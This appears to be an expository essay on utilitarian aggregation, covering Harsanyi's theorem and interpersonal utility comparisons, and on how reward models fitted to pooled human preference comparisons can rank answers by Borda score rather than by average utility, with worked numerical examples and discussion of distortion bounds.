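Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) start from a utilitarian sum that ranks outcomes without risk. If that ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions, the theorem yields a weighted version of the same sum. A critic can still doubt that the extension is possible. Weymark (2005) considers another defence, by John Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but finds it inadequate on normative grounds.

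### Comparing people

The theorem does not determine the weights either. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves the social ranking unchanged. Giving people equal weights is therefore meaningful only once their utilities have a common unit.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparing *differences* in utility from comparing *levels*. Utilitarianism requires comparing differences, for example to judge whether Ann would gain more from a concert ticket than Bob would. It does not matter who is happier to begin with, because adding 100 to all of Bob's utilities changes every total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. John Rawls's *maximin* principle requires comparing levels, because it favours the worst-off person.

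Many economists, following Lionel Robbins, have thought comparisons of utility between people meaningless because nobody can observe another person's mind. Harsanyi replies that utility depends on a person's circumstances and psychological characteristics, according to laws that are the same for everyone. A comparison of two people is then an estimate based on those laws, which may be wrong, especially across cultures, but is not meaningless. Choices cannot fully test the estimate, because laws that gave everyone with a certain characteristic utilities ten times as large would predict the same choices.

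If people's welfare can be compared, a principle of impartiality determines the weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if swapping two people's welfare levels never makes an outcome better or worse, the same function must convert welfare into utility for everyone, and the sum is unweighted. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) develop a related version of the theorem. Sen also objected that the weights might depend on the utilities themselves, and Mongin (1994) responds with a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of utilities at once.

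A common shortcut gives everyone a utility of 0 for their worst option and 1 for their best. This treats a person who barely minds which option wins the same as one whose health depends on it.

### What pooled comparisons add up

Suppose 100 people compare two options, X and Y, and their utilities are on a common scale. Sixty prefer X by 1 unit and forty prefer Y by 10. If nobody makes mistakes, X wins 60% of the comparisons, and its score in a Bradley–Terry model is ln(60/40) = 0.41 higher than Y's. But the total gain from choosing Y is 400 units, compared with 60 for X. The comparison data would be the same if the forty preferred Y by 1,000 units or by a hundredth of a unit.

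If we rescale each person's utilities so that the gap between X and Y is 1, the sum favours X by 60 to 40. Counting votes gives the same result as adding utilities when everyone cares equally about the choice.

Mistakes can make the fitted score a better guide to the sum, because people make more of them when they care less. If everyone chooses by the logistic formula with β = 1, the sixty choose X only 73% of the time, while the forty almost always choose Y. X's share falls to 44%, and Y gets the higher score. Y's score is only 0.25 higher, though, while its average utility is 3.4 higher. If the sixty answered more carefully and made mistakes less than one time in six, X would come first again, even though Y has the higher sum.

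In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study preference data with *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the answers but is missing from the program's input, such as who is answering. They prove that, for any number of alternatives, the fitted scores rank the alternatives by Borda score if every pair is equally common in the data and the model can give each alternative any score. The fitted model reproduces each alternative's total number of wins, so an alternative with a higher score must have won more often.

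When people answer without error, an alternative's Borda score depends only on how many other alternatives each person ranks below it, not on how much they prefer it to those alternatives. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention them less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority but can deprive poorer students of information they need to afford college.

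The fitted order can be wrong even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. Suppose 50% of the restaurant guests rank three wines A, B, C, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 5% rank them A, C, B. Suppose also that those who like A best care about it far more than anyone cares about B or C. Then A has the highest average utility and beats both other wines with 55% of the vote, but B gets the highest fitted score because it has the highest Borda score.

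No method can always recover the order of average utilities from error-free comparisons. The usual method recovers this order if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every alternative. This condition might hold for wines of a similar style, but it fails for an alternative that matters little to most people and a great deal to a few.

### How much average utility can be lost

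*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how large the loss can be. It defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. In its model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by the logistic formula with the same β.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose people choose an answer with utility 0 over one with utility 1 only 1% of the time, which makes β about 4.6. About 19% of people give answer A a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 81% give A a utility of 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority chooses against it only 61% of the time, so A wins about half its comparisons, as does every other answer. If each person makes only one comparison, A is almost indistinguishable from the other answers in the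 data, although its average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08.

With many alternatives and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β),

which is 2.34 in this case. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats, reaches this limit. Its mixture wins at least half its comparisons with the one that has the highest average utility, so its own average cannot be too far behind. For the usual method, which fits a single reward model, the guarantee is worse, but the distortion is at most the square of this limit, or 5.5.

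That bound no longer holds when the language model has to stay close to its original version, as it usually does in practice. Suppose 95% of people give answers A, B and C utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1, and 5% give them 0, 1 and 0. With the same β, B beats C 5.9% of the time and A beats C 4.8% of the time. If nearly all the comparisons involve C, the fitted score puts B above A, although A would win 68% of direct comparisons between them. If the original model almost never produces C, the tuned model can't produce it often either. That leaves A and B, and the tuned model produces B, with an average utility of 0.05, instead of A, with 0.19.

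Gölz and colleagues use cases like this to prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the choice of one answer in a pair depends on the other, the distortion has no limit. They warn that the same problem could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to its users' comparisons.

These are worst cases, and they do not show how much is lost with typical data. The exponential result also depends on a mismatch between the answers that people compare and those the original model tends to give. The size of the worst case without that mismatch is still unknown. Nash learning is not a complete solution either. It would also choose X in the example with 60 and 40 people, and its guarantee weakens as people make fewer mistakes.

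### Alternatives to a single score

One remedy is to predict a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, with no labels to distinguish the two kinds. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range and scored each answer by the bottom of it did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66% compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But scoring by the bottom of the range does not maximise average utility either, since it can reject an answer that most people need because a few object to it.

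Other researchers group people by their answers, train a reward model for each group, and choose what is best for the group that does worst. Grouping could separate the sixty from the forty, but even error-free comparisons would not show that the forty care ten times as much. Identifying the worst-off group also requires comparing levels of utility between groups, but each reward model has an arbitrary zero point. Developers could ask how much people would pay or which gambles they would accept, but rich people can pay more for the same benefit, and answers about gambles give each person a separate scale.

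The sum may also be undesirable, even if someone could measure it. A few people with extreme preferences could outweigh everyone else, which Siththaranjan and colleagues consider potentially dangerous. If strength of preference counts, people also gain by exaggerating it. Borda scores have a similar weakness, because voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, but they limit how much any one voter can exaggerate. Some strong preferences also have little to do with the person's own welfare, such as wanting to stop other people from reading a certain book.

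Sometimes no aggregation is necessary. If X and Y are two styles of answer, a chatbot can give X to the sixty and Y to the forty, for a total gain of 460 units, more than it could achieve by giving everyone the same style. This does not work when one decision must apply to everyone, such as whether a chatbot should help anyone who asks to write political propaganda. Majority vote gives each person equal influence over that decision, while adding up utilities gives more influence to those with more at stake, and the comparisons cannot establish which method is fairer.
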